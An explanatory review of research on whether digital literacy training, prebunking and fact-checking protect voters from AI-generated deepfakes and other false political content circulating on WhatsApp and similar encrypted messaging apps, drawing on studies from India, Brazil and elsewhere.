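# Does digital literacy training protect voters against synthetic media on messaging apps?

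## How messaging apps limit other defences, and how protection is measured

Digital literacy training, which many researchers call media literacy, teaches people how to judge and check what they see online. Governments, platforms and charities offer it as classes, short videos, games and phone messages, partly in the hope that voters will be harder to fool before an election. That hope now extends to synthetic media, which are images, video or audio that someone has made or altered with AI. People usually call synthetic media deepfakes when they pass for genuine recordings or photographs, often of a real person.

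Much of the concern centres on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Messenger, where people write to contacts and groups rather than to a public feed. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) points out that false political claims often reach citizens through these apps in most of the world, particularly in the Global South, although most research has looked at Facebook and Twitter. The difference matters for education because messaging apps remove most of the other protections a voter might have.

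### How a message travels

People on WhatsApp mostly see what somebody decided to send them, whereas a public feed shows them what an algorithm selects and what the accounts they follow have posted. Suppose someone makes a video in which a candidate appears to withdraw from the race, and posts it in a party supporters' group. A member forwards it to a family group, and a cousin there forwards it to the neighbours. A voter who receives it then sees a video from a neighbour and cannot tell who made it. Ventura and colleagues describe the most viral WhatsApp content as "quasi-anonymous" for this reason.

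A single forwarded message can reach many people. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) asked users in India and Brazil to donate messages from their larger active groups, and the median group had 104 members in India and 71 in Brazil. The study left out one-to-one chats and the smallest groups, so a typical conversation is much smaller. Only about half the messages were text. Images made up close to 40% in India, while Brazilians sent more audio and video. A later and larger Indian collection had a similar mix. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) counted about 2.65 million texts, 2.1 million images and 400,000 videos from groups in Uttar Pradesh. Most of this content is about ordinary life, including greetings and advertisements. But because so much of it is not text, a lesson about reading news headlines covers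 only part of what voters receive on their phones.

Pictures and recordings also lose information in transit. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes the main technical methods for establishing where a file came from. A camera or an AI generator can attach provenance metadata, a record of how the file was made and edited, with a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if anyone tampers with the record. It can also embed a watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that a decoder can read. A platform can compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, and compare it with a database of known items.

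Signed metadata helps only while it stays attached to the file. Sharing a photograph on WhatsApp in the normal way strips all its metadata and compresses the file, according to Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide for human rights investigators. A robust watermark may survive, but the recipient would have to take the file out of the chat and run it through the right decoder. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated actors to be able to remove even the best watermarks. They also expect more and more media to mix authentic and synthetic material, so "is this AI?" will often be too crude a question. A file with valid provenance can still have false content, because provenance shows only who signed it.

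### Why the platform cannot step in

A company that runs a public feed can read each post, look for an AI marker in the file, attach a label or a fact-checker's verdict, show the post to fewer people, or delete it. Companies do this unevenly. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* summarises a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta AI.

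End-to-end encryption prevents messaging companies from inspecting the content of messages. The sender's phone encrypts each message, and only the recipient has the key. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that encryption and decryption happen entirely on users' devices, so the company cannot read what its servers carry. WhatsApp states on its privacy page that this covers group chats as well as one-to-one messages, and that it keeps no logs of who is messaging whom. It does know a group's name, description, picture and member numbers, and it looks for behaviour typical of spam, such as an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute, but this information does not show whether a video in a family group is fake.

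Shahid, Agarwal and Vashistha (2025) write in *One Style Does Not Regulate All* that the company's paid moderators can review only the messages that users report, and that people in close-knit groups are reluctant to report each other. Group administrators, who are volunteers and usually know the members, can delete other people's messages. But Shahid and colleagues found through interviews in India and Bangladesh that administrators of family and friendship groups tended to leave problematic content up to avoid damaging relationships.

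There are exceptions, and some are growing. WhatsApp's Channels are public broadcasts, and WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* describes a test version of a label that a channel's administrator adds to AI-made media and that WhatsApp may sometimes apply itself. In private chats, software on the recipient's phone can still inspect a message after the phone has decrypted it. WhatsApp is testing a scam alert that works this way, according to Tech2's *WhatsApp could add AI content label for channels on iPhones*. PhoneArena's *Google Messages is preparing a way to flag pictures made or edited* reports on a planned check of a picture's provenance record, which would work only if the record survived being sent. Apps also differ in their encryption. Fact Crescendo's *Meta Is Not Removing End-to-End Encryption From WhatsApp* notes that Meta has dropped optional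 encrypted messages on Instagram but kept encryption as the default on WhatsApp.

WhatsApp gives recipients one clue, a double arrow on messages that users have forwarded many times. WhatsApp presents this flag as a sign that the message did not start with a close contact. The flag doesn't indicate whether a message is true, and it is often missing. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) found that 59% of the duplicates of flagged content in public political groups in Brazil carried no flag. Recipients therefore have to judge most private messages for themselves.

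### Training, prebunking and correction

*Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* identifies nine types of intervention to help that person. This section groups them into three broader categories, which differ mainly in timing and in how specific they are.

Suppose a voter receives a recording in which the cloned voice of an election official says that a polling station has moved. Digital literacy training would have come weeks or months earlier and taught general habits: finding the original source, looking for the same news elsewhere and being slow to forward. For the training to help, the voter has to recognise that these habits apply to a recording the trainer may not have foreseen.

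Prebunking, which researchers also call inoculation, means warning people about false claims or manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Context's *Prebunking* lists the usual ingredients as a forewarning, a refutation and, by analogy with a vaccine, a "weakened dose" of the misleading material. Here the election commission might send out a short example of a cloned voice and explain that the commission never announces changes by voice note. To do this, it has to guess correctly at least what kind of deception is coming.

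Correction, or debunking, means telling people that a particular claim is false after it has circulated. It can be a fact-check, which is a published verdict with the evidence for it, or a reply from another member of the group. Corrections can be very precise, but fact-checkers cannot see into private chats, so they often learn of a rumour only when somebody forwards it to a tipline, a number that accepts suspicious messages for checking. They then still have to get their verdict to the people who received the original message.

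Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, class media literacy and inoculation as help given before people see misinformation, and correction as help given afterwards. In practice these categories overlap, because a course may use last month's false rumours as examples and a fact-check may explain a trick that will be used again.

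### Discernment and general scepticism

Testing these defences only by counting how many false items people believe can mislead badly. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue that studies should also include true items and look first at discernment, which is how well a person separates true from false. They calculate it as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones.

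Suppose Amina and Ravi each judge ten true and ten false items.

| | True items believed | False items believed | False items rejected | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Ravi | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |

On the false items alone they are equally good. Yet Ravi rejects nearly everything and can barely tell the two kinds apart.

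Suppose Ravi has just taken a course, and that before it he believed six true items and five false ones, so his discernment was also 0.1 then. A study with only false items would record a drop from five to two, and the course would look successful. But it would have produced only general scepticism, a shift towards calling every item false, including the true ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern about fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation.

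Wrongly rejecting true messages does more harm when most messages are true, as Guay and colleagues stress. If Amina and Ravi each received 100 messages, 90 of them true, and judged them at the same rates as before, both would reject eight of the ten false ones, but Amina would reject nine true messages and Ravi 63. In an election, the rejected true messages might include a notice about polling hours or a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe.

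Some researchers use signal detection theory for the same purpose. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* sets out a version with four possible outcomes: accepting a true item (a hit), rejecting a true item (a miss), rejecting a false item (a correct rejection) and accepting a false item (a false alarm). Researchers use the counts of these outcomes to estimate a person's ability to tell true items from false ones separately from any leaning towards answering "real" or "fake".

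Measuring discernment involves a value judgement. Subtracting belief in false items from belief in true ones treats believing a false item as exactly as bad as believing a true item is good. Someone who thinks a single convincing deepfake could swing a close race might give false items more weight. Guay and colleagues accept other weightings if researchers state them before running the study. They also want researchers to report results for true and false items separately, because the same change in discernment can come from either.

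### Reading the size of an effect

The most reliable studies randomly assign people to a programme or a comparison group. A field experiment is a randomised trial of a programme delivered in people's ordinary surroundings rather than inside a survey.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), dividing the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages by the spread of scores among people. If the untrained group averages 13 out of 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and the trained group averages 13.6, the effect is 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person then does better than about 58% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The same 0.6-point gain would count as 0.4 SD in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 1.5. An SD effect on a quiz also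 does not convert into a percentage of voters protected from deception.

Many people who are offered training never take it up. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered a programme, whether or not they took part. If 1,000 people are invited and only the 400 who attend benefit, by 0.3 SD each, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.12 SD. Non-attenders are counted because those who attend are probably keener to begin with, and comparing only them with the untrained group would attribute the effects of that keenness to the training. The intent-to-treat effect is usually the relevant figure for a ministry deciding what to fund, though it may still overstate a programme's benefit if the experiment recruited only people who were willing to take part in research.

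Persistence is the share of an effect that remains when researchers test people again later. If the gain is 0.3 SD just after a course and 0.12 SD three months later, persistence is 40%. The effect left in the final weeks of the campaign is what matters for an election.

Studies also differ in what they measure:

- **Belief** is whether a person thinks an item is true, usually from a rating in a survey.
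- **Intention to share** is whether they report that they would forward it. People forward things they doubt, as a joke or a warning, and keep quiet about things they believe.
- **Actual sharing** is what they really send. In private chats, outsiders can observe this only if a participant hands over the messages, as Garimella and Chauchard explain.
- **Voting** means turnout and choice of candidate. The ballot is secret, so researchers must ask people how they voted or compare totals between areas.

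Tay and colleagues criticise evaluations for relying mainly on questionnaires. Questionnaires are cheap and measure belief well enough, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour, because people who have just had a lesson on false news know which answer the researcher wants.

### What must hold for training to protect an election

A good test score is an early step in a longer chain, and each of the following has to hold.

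1. **People are reached.** The programme has to find those who will vote and who might be fooled, including people who would never sign up for a course.
2. **They learn.** Their discernment improves, and they do not simply become suspicious of everything.
3. **The lesson lasts** until the campaign, when the false material arrives.
4. **It transfers to synthetic media.** This is less automatic than it sounds. Searching for an earlier copy of a picture can expose an old photograph with a new caption, but a freshly generated image may have no earlier copy to find.
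5. **They apply it inside a chat**, where the message comes from an aunt or a neighbour among dozens of others and no survey question prompts anyone to think about accuracy. Shahid and colleagues note that most users find it exhausting to verify the bulk of what they receive.
6. **Fewer people are misled**, to a degree that could affect whether they vote or whom they choose.

Overall protection is the product of the steps, so a programme that reaches one voter in ten does nothing directly for the other nine, however good the lesson. It could still help them indirectly if trained people stop forwarding false items or speak up in their groups. Tay and colleagues cite research on inoculated people becoming more confident about speaking up. On WhatsApp, though, that may mean telling an older relative in front of the whole family that they have passed on a fake.

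## What users see before elections, and what changes when they see less

What training can achieve depends partly on how much false and synthetic material reaches voters, and on whether it changes anything. Nobody knows the exact amount. CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?*, a progress report to December 2024 on an EU-funded project in India and Brazil, explains that encryption prevents researchers from knowing what proportion of all group chat content is misinformation. They rely on messages that volunteers donate, and have mostly checked only the few that went viral.

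### How much viral content is false

WhatsApp marks a message "forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of at least five people. Two teams used Garimella and Chauchard's donation tool to collect such messages from private groups, then asked people who knew the local context to check them. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) draws on small collections from India, Indonesia and Colombia. Liu and colleagues checked part of their much larger collection from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state.

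| Where and when | Donors | Viral items checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand, India, June–August 2023 | 31 | 604 | 26% |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, October–December 2023 | up to 3,500 | 2,019 | 20% |
| Indonesia, March–July 2024 | 74 | 177 | 30.5% |
| Colombia, February–August 2024 | 75 | 610 | 10.5% |

These percentages can't be used to rank countries. The Jharkhand donors were all Hindu men from one village with a history of communal tension. The Indonesians were university students who answered a call on Twitter, and the Colombians came from a database of research volunteers that probably over-represents left-wing and well-educated people. The Uttar Pradesh sample is the best of the four, because the survey team visited 100 villages and filled quotas for age, caste and religion, though not for gender. But a single fact-checker labelled the items, and the categories that Liu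 and colleagues report add up to 1,777 items, not 2,019. Out of 1,777, the false share would be nearer 23%.

Labelling is also less objective than a percentage makes it seem. For *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Nemani and Garimella hired 40 annotators from the places where they had collected messages, and at least three people judged each item. Agreement on most categories was only 0.3 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some annotators treated content as ordinary when the researchers considered it clear misinformation. A different panel could therefore have produced a noticeably different percentage.

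Only about 1.4% of the messages in Liu and colleagues' collection were viral, so if a fifth of those were false, viral misinformation made up roughly one message in 350. The share for all misinformation must be higher, since this figure leaves out false messages that never went viral and copies that lost the forwarding mark. Liu and colleagues also estimate that harmful messages spread through longer chains and reach larger audiences than normal ones.

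Much of this material has nothing to do with voting. In Indonesia the false items were mainly about health and religion, including a story about a student who died after eating chocolate and instant noodles. Political claims made up 45% of the false items in Colombia, or about 5% of everything viral there. The false items in India were more political, and most praised the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), attacked the opposition Congress party or targeted Muslims. Many were also old, and fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false posts from Jharkhand.

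Nemani and Garimella's data cover India's 2024 general election, with 5.5 million WhatsApp messages from April to September donated by 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh. Politics made up 16% of the content, although only about a tenth of the groups were explicitly political, and roughly 65% of the political messages were images or videos. About 10% of political videos were viral, compared with 1% of all messages. The researchers also matched messages to stories from prime-time television, and on average 28% of the messages about a matched story were viral. Much of what spreads before an Indian election is therefore footage and screenshots from television. This material can be slanted without being fake, in which case training in spotting fakes would not help much.

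### How much of it AI made

The most direct count of AI content in private groups is now three years old. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined more than 2,000 viral items that about 400 villagers in central and northern India had received between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were made with generative AI. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station captioned as the new one in Ayodhya, an image of Narendra Modi that supposedly showed a natural phenomenon in Fiji, and a lip-synced video of a muscular monk attacking Muslims. Others were erotic or inspirational clips.

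Garimella found these items by inspecting each piece of content by hand. That method catches crude fakes but misses good ones, and it hardly works for text, where Garimella found no AI content. The donors were also a convenience sample. Still, BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* quotes Garimella giving a similar figure during the 2024 general election: "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated." Fact-checkers told the same outlet that most falsified pictures and videos were made with simpler methods, such as editing footage or putting a misleading label on a real clip. India's deepfake helpline likewise received more videos with synthetic audio tracks than deepfakes, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

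Image, voice and video generators have become much better and cheaper since then, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to 2026. It does show that Indian parties and their supporters could fill WhatsApp with misleading material before they had these tools. Garimella argues that the BJP owes its advantage to its distribution network and gains little from generative AI, though the technology might help newer parties catch up.

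### What fact-checkers counted in 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures come from Brazil, where the fact-checking agency Lupa found 39 AI-made fakes in 2024 and 159 in 2025, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Their share of the agency's checks rose from 4.6% to 25%. The share rose more steeply than the count because Lupa published fewer checks overall, about 640 in 2025 compared with 850 in 2024, judging by these percentages. Neither the count nor the share measures what Brazilians received, because fact-checkers choose what to examine and have reason to choose AI fakes when the subject is in the news. The same caution applies to Lupa's international count. OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Democracies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that, of the AI cases among 1,294 fact-checks in more than ten languages, 81% dated from the previous two years.

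In April, Lupa's founder predicted from this trend that voters and fact-checkers would be "inundated with AI-generated content", much of it probably false (Agência Brasil, 2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that Lupa and the university FAAP identified at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June 2026, or about eight a month nationwide. This count is a minimum, and detection tools often failed to identify the items. One viral video can also reach millions of people. Still, forty known cases do not amount to an inundation, and the count cannot show how many people were misled, although the OECD's machine-written summary states that the items did mislead voters.

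Brazil's municipal elections of October 2024 give a rough comparison. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) reports 78 instances of such content over six months, on WhatsApp as well as Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The lab could not see private chats either, so its count leaves out anything that circulated only there.

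Many items in such lists are not attempts to pass off a fake as real. One of DFRLab's examples is a video that a mayoral candidate in Salvador shared of himself dancing to his campaign song. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) uses "soft fakes" for funny or flattering AI portrayals and "auth fakes" for serious ones that the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language. Indian candidates used both in 2024. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) reports that both main candidates in Argentina's 2023 presidential election used AI in their campaigns. It also mentions a video of Singapore's late prime minister Lee Kuan Yew that circulated before the country's 2025 election. The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* describes current AI imagery in Brazil as largely memes.

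The line between open campaign use and deception is not always clear. ORF America's *Brazil's Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test* explains that Brazil's electoral court bans deceptive deepfakes and requires labels on AI-made campaign content. AP (2026) reported that the court had to define "deepfake" more closely before the October 2026 vote, after Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's party convention showed AI images of his imprisoned father, the former president. Labels may also disappear. Tech Policy Press describes a Brazilian who earns about $200 a month from an AI-made political character on Instagram and sells a $20 course on making such videos, which includes instructions for removing the watermark. A viewer who receives one of these clips on WhatsApp may not know that the speaker is invented.

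Tiplines offer another partial view into messaging apps. During Brazil's 2022 election, three fact-checking organisations received 49,422 submissions from 14,959 WhatsApp users, and the electoral court's chatbot received another 223,621. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) uses these data because nobody can draw a representative sample from an encrypted service. Users forward what makes them suspicious, so a deepfake that convinces them could be missing from the data.

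None of these sources measures AI content in private chats during the latest elections. The donated Indian messages end in September 2024, before the state elections of 2025 and 2026, and Lupa and FAAP's count stops about three months before Brazil's vote. The evidence is consistent with a threat that is growing quickly from a small base and that was a minor part of political misinformation on WhatsApp when researchers last examined the groups.

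### Three weeks without WhatsApp media

To find out how receiving false material affects voters, Ventura and colleagues ran a field experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They could not ethically send people misinformation, and few Brazilians could give up WhatsApp altogether, so they removed the part of it that carries most viral rumours.

In *Deactivation Experiments*, Ventura and Tucker (2025) randomly chose some participants and paid them to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio from three weeks before the election until three days after voting. With automatic downloads off, a file stays closed until the user taps it. The researchers asked these participants not to tap and monitored whether they complied. A few days after the period ended, participants saw four true and four false headlines and said whether they had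 come across each one before and whether they thought it was true.

People in the media-free group recalled fewer of the false rumours than the comparison group did, by 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the media-free group recalled fewer rumours than about 65% of the comparison group. They also recalled fewer true stories, but that drop was considerably smaller. So people had been getting both news and rumours from WhatsApp media, especially rumours.

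Yet the two groups were equally good at judging which headlines were true, and they did not differ in well-being or polarisation. The researchers measured polarisation by asking participants how they felt about supporters of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, whether they would engage with those supporters, and what they thought about political issues.

People who had heard fewer rumours were no better at rejecting them, possibly because voters judge a political claim by whether it fits what they already think, which they can do the first time they read it, even in a survey. Another possible reason is that the treated group also missed some true news, which may have made the true headlines look less familiar.

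The effect also varied with how often participants had previously received political content on WhatsApp. Those who had received it several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became significantly worse. Exposure may well have been harming heavy recipients, which an average over all participants would not show. But Ventura and Tucker present this comparison among their additional results, separately from the ones they had registered in advance. Researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance, so this one needed a second test.

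### A longer test in three countries

The second experiment took place during the 2024 general elections in India and South Africa and the local elections in Brazil. Ventura (2025) reports in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 (more than 90%) completed the study: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil. Dropout did not differ between the groups.

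This time there were two treatments, each lasting four weeks. One group avoided WhatsApp media, as in 2022, and another limited its total time on WhatsApp. The limit was five minutes a day according to Ventura's slides, but ten according to the abstract of the preprint with the same title. The comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days. Participants again judged four true and four false headlines, and also answered questions about incivility, parties, ethnic and religious groups, and party leaders.

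The results largely repeat those from Brazil. Both the slides and the preprint, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, report that participants encountered less misinformation and less uncivil political talk, but also kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes and their ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not change. Unlike in 2022, participants felt better, particularly when they spent the saved time on offline activities.

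### Whether exposure therefore does little harm

Ventura and Tucker take a "minimalist view" of the short-term effects of WhatsApp misinformation on political attitudes. They point to similar results from studies in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram, replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or put warnings on unreliable news sites. These changes altered what people saw but left their political attitudes much the same. If this view is right, any defence against misinformation would have little effect on votes, even a course that prevented every deception.

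Removing a rumour about a candidate may change little, because the people who receive it often belong to groups that already dislike that candidate. The rumour then gives them one more reason for an opinion they would have held anyway.

But the experiments could have missed effects that matter. Their statistical power (their chance of detecting a real effect) was limited, and Ventura and Tucker call the 2022 study "low-powered". By a standard calculation, an experiment with two groups of 350 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.21 SD and will often miss smaller ones. The treatment also reduced exposure without ending it. Suppose that hearing one SD fewer rumours improved people's accuracy by 0.3 SD. The treatment cut recall by 0.38 SD, so it would have improved accuracy by 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.11 SD, roughly half of what the study could reliably detect.

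The 2024 experiment was more sensitive. If its three groups were of equal size, it could detect an effect of about 0.15 SD with all countries together, but only 0.24 to 0.27 SD within a single country. Its results therefore make a large average effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) is planning a much larger test, with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, according to its *Deactivation Experiment*. However, that test will reduce social media use for only two weeks, and its main outcomes are news knowledge, online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, not belief in rumours or voting.

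The experiment's short duration is a more serious problem, and a larger sample would not solve it. Brazilians who avoided videos for three weeks in October 2022 had already received them for years. The experiment measured only what the last few weeks added, which could be very little even if the earlier years of exposure had shaped participants' views. Participants also still lived among people who watched the videos, and a sister could repeat a rumour at dinner or send it as text. Turning off one person's downloads therefore cannot show what would happen if the whole family stopped receiving the material.

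The estimated drop in exposure relies on what participants recalled seeing. People forget headlines they have seen and sometimes report remembering ones they have not. Participants in the treated group also knew they had been avoiding media, which may have made them more likely to say a rumour was new to them. If so, the treatment reduced real exposure by less than 0.38 SD, and the lack of change in beliefs is weaker evidence that exposure is harmless.

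Finally, neither experiment reports effects on turnout or on the votes people cast. A rumour can persuade supporters to go to the polls, or provoke them to violence, without changing their opinions. Liu and colleagues note that false WhatsApp rumours about child kidnappers in India led to the killing of more than two dozen people. That evidence does not come from a controlled study, but attitude scales can miss harm this serious. The headlines in the surveys were also widely known rumours, which opponents and journalists had had time to answer. Neither experiment tested anything like a cloned voice announcing, the night before the vote, that a polling station has moved. Such a message could keep people at home without changing what they think of any candidate.

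## One hour of training before India's 2019 election

Paying people to avoid WhatsApp media changes what they receive, whereas training tries to change how they judge it. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) describes a field experiment that tested whether a single home visit could do this. The experiment took place in May 2019, during India's general election, in Gaya, a city in the northern state of Bihar.

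### Who took part

Bihar had the lowest literacy rate in India, and only 20–30% of its people had internet access. Interviewers visited every tenth house in 85 randomly chosen polling areas. To qualify, a person needed their own smartphone, six months of working internet, and WhatsApp. Only a fifth of households had anyone who qualified. Of those who did, 94.5% agreed to take part.

These rules selected people who were likely to receive political rumours but were not representative of Bihar's voters. According to the *Online Appendices for Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, their average age was 27, 91% were men and 68% supported the ruling BJP. Few older women qualified, and women in focus groups said they used their husbands' phones.

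### What the interviewers taught

Badrinathan's 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the same study, describes the visit step by step. The interviewer began with a survey about politics, media and phone use, and then demonstrated reverse image search, in which a person uploads a picture to Google to see where and when it has appeared before. The interviewer also demonstrated Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site.

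Next the interviewer took out a flyer with four viral political falsehoods, and explained why each was untrue and which tool had exposed it. Half of the trained group received a flyer with stories that favoured the BJP, and the other half received one with stories that damaged it. Both versions had the same six tips on the back. A comparison group, a third of all participants, had a similar visit about plastic pollution, so the visit alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

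The abstract describes the training as "hour-long", but according to the working paper, the whole visit took 45 to 60 minutes, including the opening survey, so the teaching probably took less than an hour.

Before leaving, the interviewer asked about two false stories from the flyer, and fewer than 5% of people called either one true. So people had listened, but the questions tested their memory, not their ability to check a story they had not just discussed.

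### How the test worked

The interviewers returned about two weeks later, after people had voted but before officials had counted the ballots, so the result could not affect the answers. They found 1,224 of the original 1,306 participants, and none of those they found refused.

Each person judged fourteen stories, twelve of them false. Six of the false stories favoured the BJP, including a claim that cow urine cures cancer and a doctored photograph of a war hero in BJP clothing. The other six damaged the party, including rumours that voting booths had cameras and that voting machines had been hacked. The two true stories were that Prime Minister Modi had a radio show and that an attack in Kashmir had killed 40 members of the security forces.

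All of this material predates today's synthetic media. The fakes were rumours, real photographs with a false story attached, and images edited with ordinary software. Reverse image search could expose the recycled photographs, but it doesn't help with a cloned voice. The experiment therefore tests whether adults pick up checking habits from a short lesson, and provides only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

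### No gain on average

Trained people classified 0.013 fewer stories correctly, on average, than untrained people. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.18 to +0.15 stories. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the interval is roughly −0.11 to +0.10 standard deviations. An effect at the upper end would be equivalent to one in seven trained people getting one more story right.

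The test left limited room for improvement. Participants correctly rejected 9.9 of the twelve false stories on average, and fewer than 10% believed any of the six least popular ones. Similarly, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines studies from 40 countries with 194,438 participants, finds that people asked to judge news rate true items as much more accurate than false ones. It suggests that people who fall for false news often do so more from a lack of motivation to use their judgement than from a lack of skill. If so, a lesson in technique addresses the smaller cause, and a survey that asks people to judge accuracy cannot measure the larger one well.

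The test is also a weak measure of discernment, because only two of its fourteen stories were true. Someone who called every story false would have scored 12, above the untrained group's average of 11.6. But the untrained group got the two true stories right 78% and 95% of the time, and training changed neither figure noticeably, so there is no sign that the lesson made people more sceptical in general.

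Badrinathan also looked at behaviour. About a quarter of the untrained group said they checked messages before forwarding them, and the trained group was no different. To measure turnout, interviewers checked people's left index fingers for the purple ink that polling staff apply, which is much better evidence than asking people whether they voted. In the untrained group, 48% had voted. Turnout in the trained group was 1.3 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

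### Supporters of the ruling party

The average combines two opposite results. Training raised the scores of people who did not support the BJP by 0.36 stories and lowered those of BJP supporters by 0.19. Most of the difference came from the six false stories that favoured the party. After training, non-supporters rejected 0.25 more of these stories and supporters rejected 0.13 fewer, which is equivalent to one in eight supporters believing one more of them.

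Badrinathan interprets this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for faults in unwelcome information and readily accept information that supports what they want to believe. A BJP supporter who hears that a story flattering to the party is false may spend the visit thinking of reasons to distrust the fact-checker, and end up more attached to the party's version of events. Belonging to a group adds to the pressure, because people who reject what their friends and family believe may suffer socially for it. If training triggers this kind of reasoning, more skill will not help much, since people can use a checking technique selectively.

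The result is worth taking seriously. The gap between supporters and non-supporters on pro-BJP stories is about three times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Badrinathan had also planned the comparison. The researchers randomised people separately within the two political camps, which they would probably not have done unless they expected party to matter. The study's registration may not prove this planning, because its number, 20190916AA, looks like a date four months after the fieldwork.

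The evidence that training harmed BJP supporters is weaker than the evidence that it affected the two camps differently. The abstract describes the supporters' decline as significant, but the standard errors in the appendices imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.27 to +0.01 for the pro-BJP stories, which just includes zero.

The untrained group's results also fit this interpretation poorly. Untrained BJP supporters rejected an average of 0.27 more pro-BJP falsehoods than untrained non-supporters did, but they should have rejected fewer if supporters protect flattering stories. They did do worse on the two falsehoods that most people believed. After training, the two camps' overall scores were almost identical. The pattern would therefore also appear if, by chance, the 130 or so untrained non-supporters were poor judges and the 280 untrained supporters were good ones. That would be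 unusual, but one experiment cannot rule it out.

Even the non-supporters' improvement may not reflect learning. They got better at rejecting stories that helped a party they did not support. Their gain on stories that damaged it was only 0.08, well within the margin of error, although few people believed those stories to begin with. Some participants in both camps may also have answered out of loyalty rather than belief. The working paper's party analysis combines the two flyers, so it does not show whether supporters reacted against corrections of their own side's stories or against the lesson as a whole.

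A second experiment would help to settle this. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) ran the closest one available, using one American and two Indian surveys, and reported it in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. They found no consistent evidence that training worked less well on headlines that suited people's politics than on headlines that did not.

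### Short written tips in the United States and India

Guess and colleagues tested a much cheaper lesson, using tips for spotting false news from a list that Facebook showed users in 14 countries in 2017. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines with shocking claims. WhatsApp later printed a version of the list in Indian newspapers. The researchers gave ten tips to a random half of their American participants and six to a random half of their Indian participants. They then asked everyone to rate headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate), and invited them back about three weeks later. Facebook helped pay for the Indian study but did not help design or analyse it.

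The two Indian samples differed greatly in education and WhatsApp use. Three quarters of the online participants were graduates and 90% used WhatsApp. The other survey took place in four largely rural constituencies of Uttar Pradesh, where 6% of participants were graduates and 11% used WhatsApp. Interviewers there read the tips and headlines aloud because many people could not read well.

| Sample | People in first survey | Change in rating of false headlines | Change in rating of mainstream headlines | Change in discernment | Discernment about three weeks later |
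|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 4,907 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| India, online | 3,273 | −0.13 | −0.07 | +0.06 | no detectable effect |
| India, face to face | 3,744 | no detectable effect | no detectable effect | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

In the United States, the share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Discernment improved by 26.5% relative to the untrained group, and about a third of that gain remained after three weeks.

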